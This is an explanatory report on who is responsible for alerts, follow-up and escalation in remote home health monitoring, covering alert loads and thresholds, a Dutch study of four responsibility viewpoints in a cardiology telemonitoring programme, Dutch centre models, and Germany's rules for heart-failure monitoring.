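# Who is responsible when care at home is partly automated: monitoring, follow-up and escalation

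## Who does what when care at home is partly automated

Remote monitoring, or telemonitoring, means collecting health readings from a patient at home and sending them to people or software that assess them. Wilkes and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital Is Not the Home*, trace it to 1961, when NASA built equipment to monitor astronauts' heart rhythm, temperature and breathing in flight. The COVID-19 pandemic brought it into ordinary care on a large scale. Health services now use it for long-term conditions such as heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes, and in virtual wards, which give patients short-term, hospital-level care at home.

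Software compares readings with limits, ranks patients by urgency and, in some programmes, gives them instructions on what to do next. Doctors, nurses, companies and families do the rest of the work. This division of work leaves open who must look at the data, who must respond, who may change the treatment and who is responsible for failures.

### One reading, ten steps

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, and the body holds on to water. The patient's weight can rise before they feel ill, so doctors ask these patients to weigh themselves every day. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues, 2017) uses a common rule from European guidelines that treats a gain of 2 kg or more in three days as a warning.

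An invented patient, a woman of 78, weighs 70.2 kg on Monday, 71.0 kg on Wednesday and 72.3 kg on Thursday morning, a gain of 1.3 kg overnight and 2.1 kg in three days. Her scale measures the weight and her phone transmits it. Software compares it with her earlier weights and raises an alert, a message it produces when a reading, a trend or missing data meets a set rule. A nurse reviews the alert alongside her blood pressure and list of drugs, then phones her and learns that her ankles are swollen. Somebody has to decide whether the gain is fluid or the effect of a heavy meal. If it is fluid, the patient follows the advice to take an extra dose of her diuretic, a drug that makes her pass more urine. The nurse records the call, checks over the next two days that the weight is falling, and only then closes the alert.

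Several parties can be responsible for these steps. The treating clinician is the doctor or other professional in charge of her heart failure treatment. The monitoring service is the team that receives and reviews the data, and it may belong to a hospital, a practice or a company. A vendor supplies devices, software or staff under contract. Community services, such as district nursing, general practice and home care, look after her outside hospital.

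| Step | Who can hold it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Patient, relative, home nurse, care-home staff | She skips the reading or keeps her shoes on |
| Transmit | Patient's phone, vendor's network | The connection drops and the reading arrives late |
| Analyse | Software, with limits from a clinician | The limit does not suit this patient |
| Raise an alert | Software | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody has open |
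| Review | Monitoring service, or the treating clinician's own staff | The alert waits in a queue |
| Contact | Monitoring nurse, practice, district nurse | She does not pick up the phone |
| Decide | Treating clinician, or a nurse under a written protocol | The nurse lacks authority and the doctor is away |
| Act | Patient, relative, district nurse, ambulance crew | She mishears the dose |
| Record | Whoever made the decision | The note stays in the vendor's system |
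| Close | Monitoring service or treating clinician | Each assumes that the other has checked |

Technical accounts of remote monitoring tend to cover only about the first half of this table. *An Infrastructure Framework for Remote Patient Monitoring Interventions and Research* (Claggett, 2024) divides the infrastructure into collection, transmission and storage, analysis, and presentation to the clinician. The steps after that depend on staffing and authority, and programmes differ most there. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) describes a French programme for about 568 older people with heart failure. Patients fill in a questionnaire twice a week, and relatives, home nurses or care-home staff do it when the patient cannot. Software grades the answers green, orange or red. Specialist nurses then phone, and they may adjust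 diuretic tablets under a protocol without waiting for a doctor.

Even when the steps are assigned, the outcome depends on who is on shift. Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues gave 16 experienced clinicians simulated caseloads built from real patients' data. Two clinicians looking at the same alert agreed on whether it needed action only about 60 to 70% of the time. Their agreement score was roughly 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study was small and the clinicians could not phone a real patient, but disagreement this large is hard to attribute to the simulation alone.

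### How much the software does

At the lowest level of automation, the software only passes data on. A nurse opens each patient's chart and reads the numbers, and a bad reading has no effect unless someone looks at it.

At the next degree of automation, the software does triage, sorting alerts or patients by urgency. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in the blood pressure programme at the Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam. In one year, 174 patients generated 17,293 alerts. The software processed 13,647 of them without a nurse, including 11,769 that were only about a late or missing measurement. Nurses handled the other 3,646. Grouped by patient and day, these came to 2,101 tasks, of which 475 led to a call or message and 150 to a change of treatment. Clinicians had chosen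 beforehand which alerts would reach a nurse, so every automatic closure followed from a human judgement made earlier about patients in general.

Software can also advise or treat the patient directly. Medly, a heart failure programme in Toronto, sorts each morning's readings into one of nine states and shows a matching message in the patient's app. According to *Outcomes of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program*, one such message instructs patients to take their prescribed diuretic when their weight change passes a limit that the clinical team has set. Staff get an alert too, but the woman of 78 might swallow the tablet before anyone opens it. The doctor would have made the decision weeks earlier, when setting the limit and writing the prescription. A wrong limit would then lead to the wrong treatment, whereas in Rotterdam it would lead to an unnecessary phone call or a missed one. With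 insulin pumps that adjust their own dose, the patient does not even have to act.

### Why home readings are noisier

Many later problems begin with the measurement. In hospital, trained staff take readings from a patient who is awake, still and in the right position, but at home the same patient may have just climbed the stairs. A hospital finger probe estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the finger. A wearable armband or patch reads light reflected from the skin, so movement, bright light and changes in blood flow disturb it more. Wilkes and colleagues describe using the wearable as trading accuracy for adherence, because patients will not wear the more accurate finger probe all day.

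They report that among 5,418 patients with home blood pressure cuffs, about a fifth of upper (systolic) readings differed from the previous day's by more than 20 mmHg. Wearable monitors transmitted data only 79% of the time. Hospital blood pressure readings can also be far off, as they point out, but a hospital nurse who doubts a number can go and look at the patient.

In one of their cases, a man in his nineties was at home with a skin infection and a wearable monitor. When his oxygen level fell in his sleep, a nurse rang his caregiver, who woke him and put a shop-bought probe on his finger. The probe showed a normal value. The wearable still showed a low one because its software reported a median over a longer period, so it looked faulty. It had in fact detected sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing during sleep), which a sleep study later confirmed. The correct alert led to a night-time call,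 a dispute about the equipment and the sleep study, but it brought him little benefit because the finding was unlikely to change the outlook for a man of his age.

All the authors work for Best Buy Health, which sells home monitoring, so they have reason to present gaps in the data as tolerable for clinicians. Their measurements of the noise itself are easier to believe, because they hardly make the product look good.

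### The alert load of 500 patients

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitoring service follows 500 patients, and each sends one reading a day. On an average day, one patient is getting worse. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alert for 90% of patients who are getting worse, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it raises no alert for 95% of stable patients.

- True alerts: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 a day.
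- False alerts: 499 × 0.05 = about 25 a day.
- All alerts: about 26 a day, of which 0.9 ÷ 25.85, or about 3.5%, are true.
- Nurse time at 12 minutes an alert: about 310 minutes, a little over five hours.

The software wrongly flags only one stable patient in twenty, but because stable patients far outnumber unstable ones, the nurse opens about 28 false alerts for every true one.

Real programmes look similar to the invented service, or worse. *Remote Patient Monitoring and Digital Therapeutics Enhancing the Continuum of Care* (Marier-Tétrault, Bebawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Montreal pilot in which 32 heart failure patients set off 1,322 alerts in 12 weeks. The nurse needed to open the medical record for 41 alerts and made 34 calls. The calls led to nine medication changes, two referrals to the emergency department, one urgent clinic visit and one referral to a heart rhythm specialist,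 which together amount to about 1% of the alerts. Each patient set off alerts roughly ten times as often as in the invented service, but the nurse dismissed most of them quickly and spent 15 to 30 minutes a day on the dashboard for 30 patients. At that pace, 500 patients would take four to eight hours a day, not counting calls.

The 90% sensitivity is well above the figures Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues cite: 13% for the rule of 2 kg in three days, 33% for a method that follows the trend in weight, and 60% for one that measures fluid in the chest electrically. They multiplied each figure by how often clinicians in their simulation responded to a true alert with real concern, which gave 6%, 25% and 27%. The chest measurement lost most of its advantage because the clinicians did not trust or could not interpret it. A service can therefore buy better software and catch hardly any more patients.

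Alert workloads differ widely for other diseases and sensors. *Digital assessment in myasthenia gravis* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction model for myasthenia gravis, which causes fluctuating muscle weakness. The model caught 65 to 82% of the events it was designed to predict, with one or two false alarms per patient per week. For 500 patients, that is 70 to 140 false alarms a day. By contrast, *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* reports about one alert per patient per year from sensors inside implanted heart devices, and a workload of 0.57 full-time staff per 1,000 patients. Only people who already need such an implant can have this monitoring.

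#### A weekend without staff

Suppose the invented service has a nurse only from Monday to Friday. On Monday she has about 78 alerts from three days, which will take her about fifteen and a half hours to work through. Two or three of them are true but look much like the rest, and the oldest alerts have waited 48 hours. If she can spend eight hours a day on alerts, she catches up on Thursday. If she can spend only six, she never catches up, because a week of alerts takes 36 hours and she has 30.

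The Rotterdam nurses work office hours, and the programme combines each patient's weekend alerts into one task for Monday. This delay is easier to defend for blood pressure, which is treated over weeks, than for heart failure. In Toronto's Medly programme, nurse practitioners act on alerts on weekdays and the responsible physician covers evenings and weekends, according to *User-Centered Adaptation of an Existing Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program*. This takes up doctors' time, but there is demand for out-of-hours cover. When Wilkes and colleagues followed 30 patients at home after a cell-based cancer treatment, monitoring nurses made 1,102 calls in response to alarms over four months, 63% of them outside clinic hours.

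#### What moving the threshold does

A service that cannot cope with its alerts can change the limit that triggers them. The figures below, again invented, are for the same 500 patients.

| Limit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | Nurse hours a day | Deteriorations with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 97% | 85% | 76 | 15 | About 1 a month |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 26 | 5 | About 3 a month |
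| Wide | 70% | 98% | 11 | 2 | About 9 a month |

Going from the middle limit to the wide one saves the nurse three hours a day, but six more patients a month have to notice for themselves that something is wrong. The work passes to them, their families and the emergency department. A tight limit returns the work to the nurse, and stable patients have to take calls they don't need.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues ran this calculation on real data. Raising the limit for a single systolic reading from 170 to 180 mmHg would have removed 54% of those alerts, and they judged the change relatively safe. But 29% of the original alerts had led a nurse to contact the patient or adjust treatment, and a higher limit would probably have removed some of those. The study had no clinical records to show what would have followed, and two of its authors work for the company that makes the platform, one as chief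 executive. The programme also reviewed the 25 patients who accounted for nearly half of the nurses' work. It discharged seven of them to ordinary care because they lacked digital skills or could not keep to the schedule. Their alerts stopped, and the outpatient clinic took over monitoring these patients.

### Responsible in which sense

If the woman's alert had come on a Saturday and she had been in hospital by Sunday night, asking who was responsible could mean several things. Responsibility for a task belongs to whoever had to do it, and nobody had the task of reading alerts on Saturday. Professional responsibility is what a doctor or nurse owes a patient under the standards of the profession, which here includes whether her cardiologist should have enrolled her in a weekday service. Organisational responsibility covers staffing, equipment, training and handovers, and the hospital chose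 the service's hours. Legal liability concerns whether a court can make someone pay, and it follows separate rules.

Accountability, the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, applies to all of these and can lie with someone other than the person who did the task. For example, a hospital that hires a vendor to read the alerts may still have to answer to the patient for an alert the vendor missed.

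*Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a literature review, finds that writers use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability, clinical responsibility, institutional governance and vendor obligations, and finds all four poorly specified in hospitals. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is conducting its *Safety accountability and oversight thematic review* partly to clarify these terms.

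Loose wording tends to leave the clinician responsible for everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites thirteen papers that agree the clinician remains responsible when software contributes to a decision. Only two point out that vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow increasingly shape that decision. In Rotterdam, the rules closed nearly four in five alerts before a nurse saw them, which supports their point.

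### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute in different ways to what an organisation does, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this general problem in the 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

*Safety management* (HSSIB, 2025) describes a case in which the problem arose without any software. A hospital discharged Ros, a woman with multiple sclerosis, dementia and an open wound, on a Friday afternoon with a plan for palliative care. Her general practice was closed at weekends and learned of the discharge on Monday. The community service did not know either, and she went without the planned care. Providers told the investigators that once they had referred or discharged a patient, responsibility passed to the next provider.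 Nobody required the next provider to acknowledge it. Ros's husband, Norman, carried her medical history from one service to another and worried about making mistakes.

Thompson argues against blaming one individual, who often could not have prevented the harm, and against blaming only the organisation, which makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. But he thinks individuals can bear more responsibility than they usually admit. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails as an excuse because everyone could use it, leaving nobody responsible. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. A manager can be at fault without having foreseen this patient's Saturday alert, because they should have foreseen that alerts nobody reads would sooner or later include a serious one.

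Thompson's own proposal is to name particular people in advance who will watch over how the organisation is built, change it or recommend changes, and answer for that work. They need enough independence to object and enough inside knowledge to see the faults, and he admits that these two needs are in tension. He had oil spills and terrorist attacks in mind. A monitoring service is far smaller than the organisations involved in those, and one person can follow a reading through all ten steps in an afternoon, so the proposal is probably easier to carry out here.

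### What to settle before the first patient joins

There is no agreed standard of care for responding to data from the home, as Wilkes and colleagues note, and a team that responds as it would in hospital will ring patients constantly. Until a standard exists, much depends on each service's own written procedures.

- The hours during which somebody reads alerts, and what patients hear about the remaining hours. A patient who believes that a nurse is watching at three in the morning may wait for a call instead of making one.
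- The first reviewer for each kind of alert, with a deputy for holidays and illness, and what that person may change without asking a doctor.
- Who sets each patient's limits, who may alter them, and who hears about the alteration.
- The response time for each level of urgency, and whether the clock starts when the software raises the alert or when a nurse opens it.
- What happens when no reading arrives. The cause may be a flat battery or a patient too ill to reach the scale. Medly places an automatic reminder call if there is nothing by 10 a.m., according to *Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring*. Somebody still has to decide after how many silent days a person should phone or visit. Wang and colleagues add a plan for outages, when every patient goes silent at once.
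- The route for escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority, skill or speed of response. HSSIB separates escalating a risk, which can transfer accountability for it, from reporting a risk, where the sender keeps it. A nurse who emails a cardiologist on Friday evening needs to know which of the two she has just done, and the cardiologist has to confirm receipt.
- The emergency route. A patient with chest pain or severe breathlessness should call an ambulance without first entering a reading in the app, and she needs to hear that on the day she gets the scale.

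## A Dutch heart-monitoring programme and its four views of responsibility

When researchers asked patients and staff of a Dutch heart-monitoring programme who was responsible for what, about eight years after it began, they disagreed. *How telemonitoring impacts the responsibilities of patients and healthcare professionals in cardiology* (Meier, Bak and colleagues, 2026) describes a private outpatient clinic that monitors around 4,000 patients at home. The clinic is independent of the hospitals where the treating cardiologists decide which patients are suitable and enrol them. The study doesn't name the programme, but its references suggest it is HartWacht, a service of Cardiologie Centra Nederland (CCN).

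### What the clinic does

The programme has three care pathways. The first is for patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), unexplained palpitations or near-fainting. They place a finger on each of two electrodes for 30 seconds, and the device records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Software in the manufacturer's app classifies the trace as normal rhythm, possible atrial fibrillation, unclassified or unreadable. The patient can add a note on how they felt, but the clinic receives nothing until the patient taps "send". The monitoring team reviews every ECG it receives. Depending on the result, someone contacts the patient within a working day, consults a doctor, or both.

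The pathway for resistant hypertension is for patients whose blood pressure stays high in the cardiologist's office even though they take at least three classes of blood pressure drug. Their cuff readings reach the clinic automatically. Assistants check the readings against a protocol and either wait for more, phone the patient with lifestyle advice, or arrange a phone appointment with the treating cardiologist. Heart failure patients follow much the same routine but also use a weighing scale.

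The clinic monitors ECGs during office hours, Monday to Friday. In an emergency, or if they are unsure, patients should call 112 or go to hospital. When the programme started in June 2016, the trade site SmartHealth called it a 24-hour "telecardiologist", which does not match the present hours. Cardiologie Centra Nederland's *Algemene Gebruikersvoorwaarden Patiënt* (2023), the terms that HartWacht patients accept, warn that home readings give a limited picture and that a patient may have a treatable abnormality even if the team finds none. They also require patients to report faulty equipment and send readings as often as instructed.

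The service costs €170 for 120 days. Dutch health insurance covers it, but only after the patient has paid the yearly excess of at least €385. A patient with no other medical bills who stays for three periods in one calendar year would pay €340 for the first two and €45 towards the third.

### How Q-methodology finds a viewpoint

In Q-methodology, people rank statements against one another on a grid with a fixed number of places, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so they cannot agree with every statement as they could in an ordinary survey. The researchers then look for people who ranked the statements in similar ways.

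Suppose a nurse places five statements at +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and a colleague does the same but swaps the top two. To calculate the correlation between their rankings, multiply the two positions of each statement, add up the products and divide by 10, the total for two identical rankings. The result is (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.9, close to perfect agreement. A patient who places the same statements, in the first nurse's order, at −1, −2, +1, +2 and 0 has a correlation of −0.6 with that nurse. The researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in such correlations, to identify groups of people with similar rankings. They then take a weighted average of each group's rankings as a "viewpoint" and interpret it with the help of interviews.

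Meier and colleagues began with 45 statements and cut them to 16, partly to leave busy staff more time to talk. The 30 participants were patients, nurses, medical assistants, technicians, physicians and one manager. Between March and December 2024, they ranked the statements and explained their choices. Four viewpoints accounted for 59% of the variation in the rankings. Twenty-four participants fitted exactly one viewpoint, in groups of ten, two, seven and five.

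The group of two is weak evidence for a viewpoint, and the researchers excluded another person whose ranking was moderately opposed to it. They chose participants for variety, so the group sizes do not show how common each view is among Dutch patients or staff. They invited people by email, and most participants had good digital skills. The monitoring team had only five nurses and four assistants, so the researchers could not compare the three care pathways. One author is affiliated with CCN.

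### The four viewpoints

The group of ten holds the view called *Balancing act*. They think patients must measure accurately, often with help from relatives or friends, but they doubt that many understand the results, so they don't expect patients to raise the alarm. Nurses and assistants are the first point of contact and decide how to respond, which adds to their work while cardiologists' consultations get shorter. Like the other groups, they hold developers responsible for reliable devices. They disagree among themselves about enrolment. Two assistants, two cardiologists and a patient saw it as the cardiologist's job. Two other cardiologists said they knew too little about the system and that the programme was responsible for running it.

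*From clinical observers to remote monitors* argues that nurses' role changes most. Nurses can no longer observe patients directly, but they notice abnormal readings first and so take on more of the medical decisions. In this view, that does not add to their workload. Nurses should also help choose who joins the programme, because they know more about patients' motivation and digital skills. Patients should understand their readings, with a nurse's guidance, but they should share with staff the duties of measuring accurately and reporting problems, because otherwise an assertive patient would get better care than a shy one. Cardiologists check the readings again and share responsibility with the developer if faulty equipment leads to a wrong decision.

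Seven participants held the view called *Isolated responsibility*, in which everyone has their own task. Most patients understand their readings and should take them correctly, and seeing the numbers helps them keep to their treatment. Only staff should act on the numbers. Nurses follow the protocol and do not decide on further examinations, although some feel responsible for more than the protocol assigns them. Cardiologists have more data and a larger part in decisions. They must be able to trust the equipment, and if a technical failure causes a medical error, the developer is responsible.

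The five participants in *Responsible but not alone* expect the most from patients, who should measure accurately, tell staff when a reading is abnormal and supply the context the nurse needs. One patient preferred to manage without help from family. Nurses do much the same job as before, but remotely. Cardiologists see less of their patients, but the relationship does not suffer. Staff share responsibility for medical decisions, so no single professional or developer is to blame for a decision based on a faulty reading.

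These differences would matter to the 78-year-old woman whose weight rose by 2.1 kg in three days. A nurse who thinks patients are "responsible but not alone" would expect her to phone on Thursday morning and mention her swollen ankles. If the woman believes acting on readings is the staff's job, she will wait for a call. The nurse will still see her weight, because the team reviews all readings, but may take her silence to mean that she feels well.

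### Where they agree and where they divide

Meier and colleagues report three points common to all four viewpoints: patients are responsible for taking and sending accurate readings, the nurse's role is changing, and developers are responsible for reliable devices. But the rankings, which run from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement), show less consensus than this suggests.

| Statement, in brief | Balancing act | Observers to monitors | Isolated responsibility | Responsible but not alone |
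|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are responsible for accurate readings | +3 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| The nurse's role changes | +2 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Patients must alert staff to abnormal readings | −2 | −2 | −3 | +2 |

In a forced ranking, participants may mildly agree with a statement they place at zero, because they have given the higher places to other statements. The agreement about developers is also limited. Everyone wants devices that work, but when a device fails and a doctor makes a wrong decision as a result, only the "isolated responsibility" group holds the developer alone responsible.

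The sharpest division is over whether patients must raise the alarm. Under three of the four viewpoints, which cover 19 of the 24 participants, they have no such duty. The Dutch associations of general practitioners (LHV) and nurses (V&VN) take the other side in their *Position paper Telemonitoring in de thuissituatie* (2023), under which the patient contacts the professional in an agreed way when a reading crosses a critical limit. The associations add that it is still unclear how far a professional must check the quality of home readings.

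Hospital leaflets also leave much to the patient's judgement. Noordwest, a Dutch hospital, tells patients that while it is adjusting their drugs, or while their blood pressure is unstable, it reads their home measurements on Tuesday and Friday afternoons. Maasstad Ziekenhuis, in *gebruik van thuismeten app bij hartfalen*, tells heart failure patients with complaints that cannot wait three working days to phone the cardiology clinic, or the out-of-hours GP service at night and at weekends. Jeroen Bosch Ziekenhuis tells its patients not to call the monitoring centre in an emergency. These instructions are sensible for a service with limited hours, but patients can follow them only if they can tell which complaints can wait.

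Many patients assume that someone else is monitoring their health. One heart failure patient in *Patients' Experiences of Nurse-Led eHealth Interventions for Chronic Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, believed that if anything happened, a person "on the other end" would see it. *Remotely Monitored Patients' Experiences of the Interpersonal Patient–Nurse Relationship*, another review, found similarly reassured patients, as well as some who did not want to disturb the nurse. Such patients will be the least likely to raise the alarm when a service relies on them to do so.

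Whether patients understand their readings depends partly on the service. In *The process of self-care in patients with heart failure*, patients became more confident in following their own data as a nurse gave them regular feedback. So the "balancing act" group may be right about patients who have just received a scale by post with online instructions, while the "isolated responsibility" group may be right about patients who have had months of phone calls.

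### What follows from the disagreement

Meier and colleagues trace several problems to these unsettled duties. If no one is clearly responsible for explaining the programme, patients arrive without knowing that they may have to pay, and some are anxious about how their care will work. Nurses and assistants then have to explain it, which adds to their workload. Cardiologists lose their overview of follow-up and are unsure what to do next. Patients in the same programme may also get different care, because one nurse expects them to report how they feel while another asks relatives and offers more support.

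The evidence for these effects comes from interviews. The researchers did not count extra calls, late treatments or hospital admissions. They cite the Philips heart monitor failure as a warning of how badly things can go, but they describe the device as revoked, while the US regulator, the FDA, describes a correction.

Some evidence on workload points the other way. Leenen, Lok-Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing activities and associated workload of nurses in virtual care centres*, surveyed 19 nurses at six Dutch hospital monitoring centres. The median workload rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 8.7 for planned handling of alerts and 6.8 for decisions based on a protocol. Writing protocols for new digital pathways was the hardest task, at 49.8. The survey included only nurses who had stayed for at least a year, and just seven of the 19 were consistent in weighing the different kinds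 of strain against one another. Both studies could still be right, because reading alerts may be light work once the rules exist, while writing the rules, or explaining a programme that no one else has explained, takes much more effort.

*Nurses' perspectives on remote healthcare delivery and its implications for practice* reports that nurses also worried about not knowing who would be legally responsible for an error in remote care. They wanted standard records in case a patient or relative later disputed what had happened.

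Meier and colleagues propose defining which data are good enough to act on and which tasks patients and staff are competent to perform. They also want patients, staff, insurers and manufacturers to discuss their different views before a programme starts and while it runs. Discussion may help with the harder question of what to expect of patients. One line in the referral procedure could settle the dispute over who explains the costs.

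### Central and departmental teams

HartWacht is only one way to organise remote monitoring. *Remote Patient Monitoring Is Scaling Without a Clear Organizational Model* (Peters, 2026) describes four arrangements in Dutch hospitals. A department can monitor its own patients, one centre can monitor patients for the whole hospital, an outside centre can do so for one or more hospitals, or a hospital can keep certain pathways and outsource others. The head of one centre told Peters that they had chosen their model without evidence for it, because they believed in it.

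Germany has binding rules on how duties are divided in heart failure care, but Dutch hospitals have settled much of this locally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) visited two hospitals that sent patients home with oxygen meters. According to its *Factsheet thuismonitoring COVID 19 patienten* (2021), one hospital handed the monitoring to each patient's general practitioner, and the other monitored patients itself. Both had a written protocol assigning the tasks.

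Huynen, Peters and van Geffen (2026) interviewed 12 professionals from three centres for *The organization of virtual care centers*. Two of the centres each belonged to a single hospital, and the third served several. The shared centre had 23,000 patients and the equivalent of 50 full-time staff, or 460 patients per full-time position, compared with about 200 and 46 at the single-hospital centres. These ratios show how many patients a nurse may have to deal with, but they do not measure efficiency because the centres treat different conditions.

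#### Who knows the patient

Departmental staff usually know the patient's history. Nurses in a single-hospital centre may not, but they can talk to the specialist in the corridor. In a shared centre, a cardiologist may assess readings from a colleague's patient at another hospital. In *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*, a nurse who covered for colleagues said she was overwhelmed by alerts for patients she didn't know and "just did the bare minimum."

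The problem remains even when the work stays inside one hospital. A nurse told Huynen and colleagues that a cardiologist may know a patient is being monitored while a surgeon in the same building does not. A cardiologist said that patients believed she had looked at their readings when the centre had handled them.

The findings warrant some caution because the researchers interviewed no patients, much of the criticism of shared centres came from staff at a single-hospital centre, and van Geffen works in a hospital's home-monitoring department. The study also does not show that patients do better with a nurse they know.

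#### Who decides

At one single-hospital centre, a nurse estimated that she forwarded about 20% of alerts to a specialist and dealt with the rest herself. The shared centre adds a front office, where staff without nursing training handle technical problems such as installing the app. Nurses and specialists from the participating hospitals deal with the medical alerts under common protocols. These protocols are hard to agree on, and a nurse there said one protocol could still leave seven regional procedures to align.

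*Organizing Telemonitoring* (Elferink, Roest and colleagues, 2025) compared central monitoring with monitoring by departments in four Dutch hospitals. Interviewees preferred central teams for vital signs that produce many urgent alerts, and departments for long-term conditions with few urgent alerts, where staff can answer messages between appointments. One project leader estimated that more than 1,000 such patients required about one full-time post. In both models, nurses took over tasks from doctors and nurse practitioners, who now supervised them. Doctors trusted this arrangement more readily when they had helped to write the protocols and set limits for individual patients, and when the nurses took over gradually, starting with administrative tasks.

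A centre's size also affects its opening hours. The head of the shared centre told Huynen and colleagues that 2,000 patients would not produce enough alerts to justify an evening or night shift. A large centre can therefore cover weekends more easily, but the nurse who answers on Saturday is less likely to know the patient.

General practitioners do not want to take on this work by default. For patients who go home early but remain under the hospital's care, LHV and V&VN hold that final responsibility stays with the specialist and the hospital. If the hospital expects a general practitioner to do anything, it first needs that doctor's consent and a personal handover.

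#### Who pays

Dutch insurers pay hospitals under the same scheme whether a central team or a department does the monitoring. According to the Dutch decision guide *overzicht telemonitoring vormen duiding en beslisschema*, payment requires that the specialist in charge interpret the data or be responsible for whoever does, and that monitoring replace regular specialist care. The insurer and provider must also have a contract for each care pathway.

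Elferink and colleagues found that hospitals still earn more from in-person appointments. Hospitals pay for monitoring staff and software in advance, then lose income when monitoring prevents visits and admissions. "I'm organizing my own downfall," said one project leader, whose hospital was losing millions of euros on monitoring.

At Jeroen Bosch Ziekenhuis, home monitoring counts towards the patient's insurance excess unless a general practitioner requested it.

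#### Which patients can carry responsibility

Staff at all three centres that Huynen and colleagues studied said that monitoring requires some self-management. Taking part is voluntary, and staff may judge a patient unsuitable because of a medical condition, age, limited digital skills or a language barrier. A nursing manager described assessing how much responsibility each patient could handle.

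This selection makes it hard to tell what monitoring does for patients. Staff reported that people learned from their readings, for example when their weight went up the day after a barbecue and a few beers. But the researchers point out that patients who seem independent under monitoring may have been admitted because they already were. The HartWacht study has a similar gap, since nearly every participant was comfortable with digital tools. It calls for future research to include patients whom programmes have removed because they lacked those skills, as Rotterdam did with some of its blood pressure patients. Those patients could say the most about whether the duties were reasonable.

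## Germany's rules for heart failure: the treating doctor and the monitoring centre

Germany's national rules for heart failure monitoring divide the work between two doctors. The treating doctor, often a general practitioner, decides on treatment. A cardiologist who runs a monitoring centre (*telemedizinisches Zentrum*) looks after the equipment, reviews the data and passes on alerts. The treating doctor must then confirm receiving them. Nobody required this confirmation when the English hospital sent Ros home on a Friday.

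### How monitoring became an insured service

About nine in ten people in Germany have statutory health insurance. Hospitals may use a new method on these patients unless the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) forbids it. Doctors outside hospitals may bill for a new method only after the committee has approved it, as Gerlinger, Sonk and Evers-Wölk explain in *Stand und Perspektiven der Telemedizin* (2025), a report for the German parliament. Doctors, hospitals and insurers have members on the committee and must follow its decisions.

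GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' national association, asked for a review in December 2018, and the committee approved the method on 17 December 2020. Doctors could bill for it from January 2022. The detailed duties are in KBV and GKV-Spitzenverband's *Qualitätssicherungsvereinbarung Telemonitoring bei Herzinsuffizienz* (2022), a quality agreement that took effect on 1 April 2022. KBV represents the doctors who treat patients with statutory insurance.

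The evidence for the decision was moderate. IQWiG, the institute that assesses studies for the committee (G-BA), found four suitable trials and rated all of them at high risk of bias. According to G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Richtlinie* (2020), IQWiG saw an "indication" of fewer deaths from any cause, but only among patients without depressive symptoms, and a weaker "hint" of fewer cardiovascular deaths. G-BA did not have enough data to judge whether the monitoring was cost-effective, so it assumed that it was. In its press release, G-BA (2020) said the studies proved that patients benefit, a stronger claim than IQWiG had made.

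A patient has to meet four conditions:

- Ordinary or light exertion brings on symptoms (classes II and III on the New York Heart Association scale), and the heart's main chamber pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. This share is the ejection fraction.
- The patient has an implanted defibrillator or a resynchronisation device, which coordinates the heart's contractions, or has been in hospital for acute worsening of heart failure in the past year. An ordinary pacemaker does not count, although the press release uses that word.
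- Treatment follows the guidelines.
- Nothing is likely to prevent the transmission of data or the patient's self-management.

The private insurers' association, PKV-Verband (2026), also accepts patients with an ejection fraction above 40% if they were in hospital for acute worsening in the previous 12 months.

### From the scale to the prescription

In Germany, the 78-year-old woman whose weight rose by 2.1 kg in three days would qualify for monitoring if she had an ejection fraction of 35% and had spent a week in hospital last autumn. Her general practitioner, a cardiologist, or a kidney or lung specialist could be the treating doctor without special approval. If several doctors treat her heart failure, one of them must take the role so that the centre knows whom to contact.

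The treating doctor decides with the patient that monitoring is appropriate and explains it to her. KBV's *Telemonitoring bei Herzinsuffizienz* (2022), a guide for treating doctors, advises them to get the patient's written consent to taking part and to data sharing. The doctor then sends the centre details of the patient's diagnoses, drugs, allergies and earlier admissions.

The centre checks that the patient meets the conditions, sets up the equipment and teaches her to use it. It may have a vendor do the set-up and teaching. A cardiologist who holds a licence to check implanted heart devices must be responsible for the monitoring itself. Nurses and medical assistants can do part of it under that cardiologist's guidance and regular supervision.

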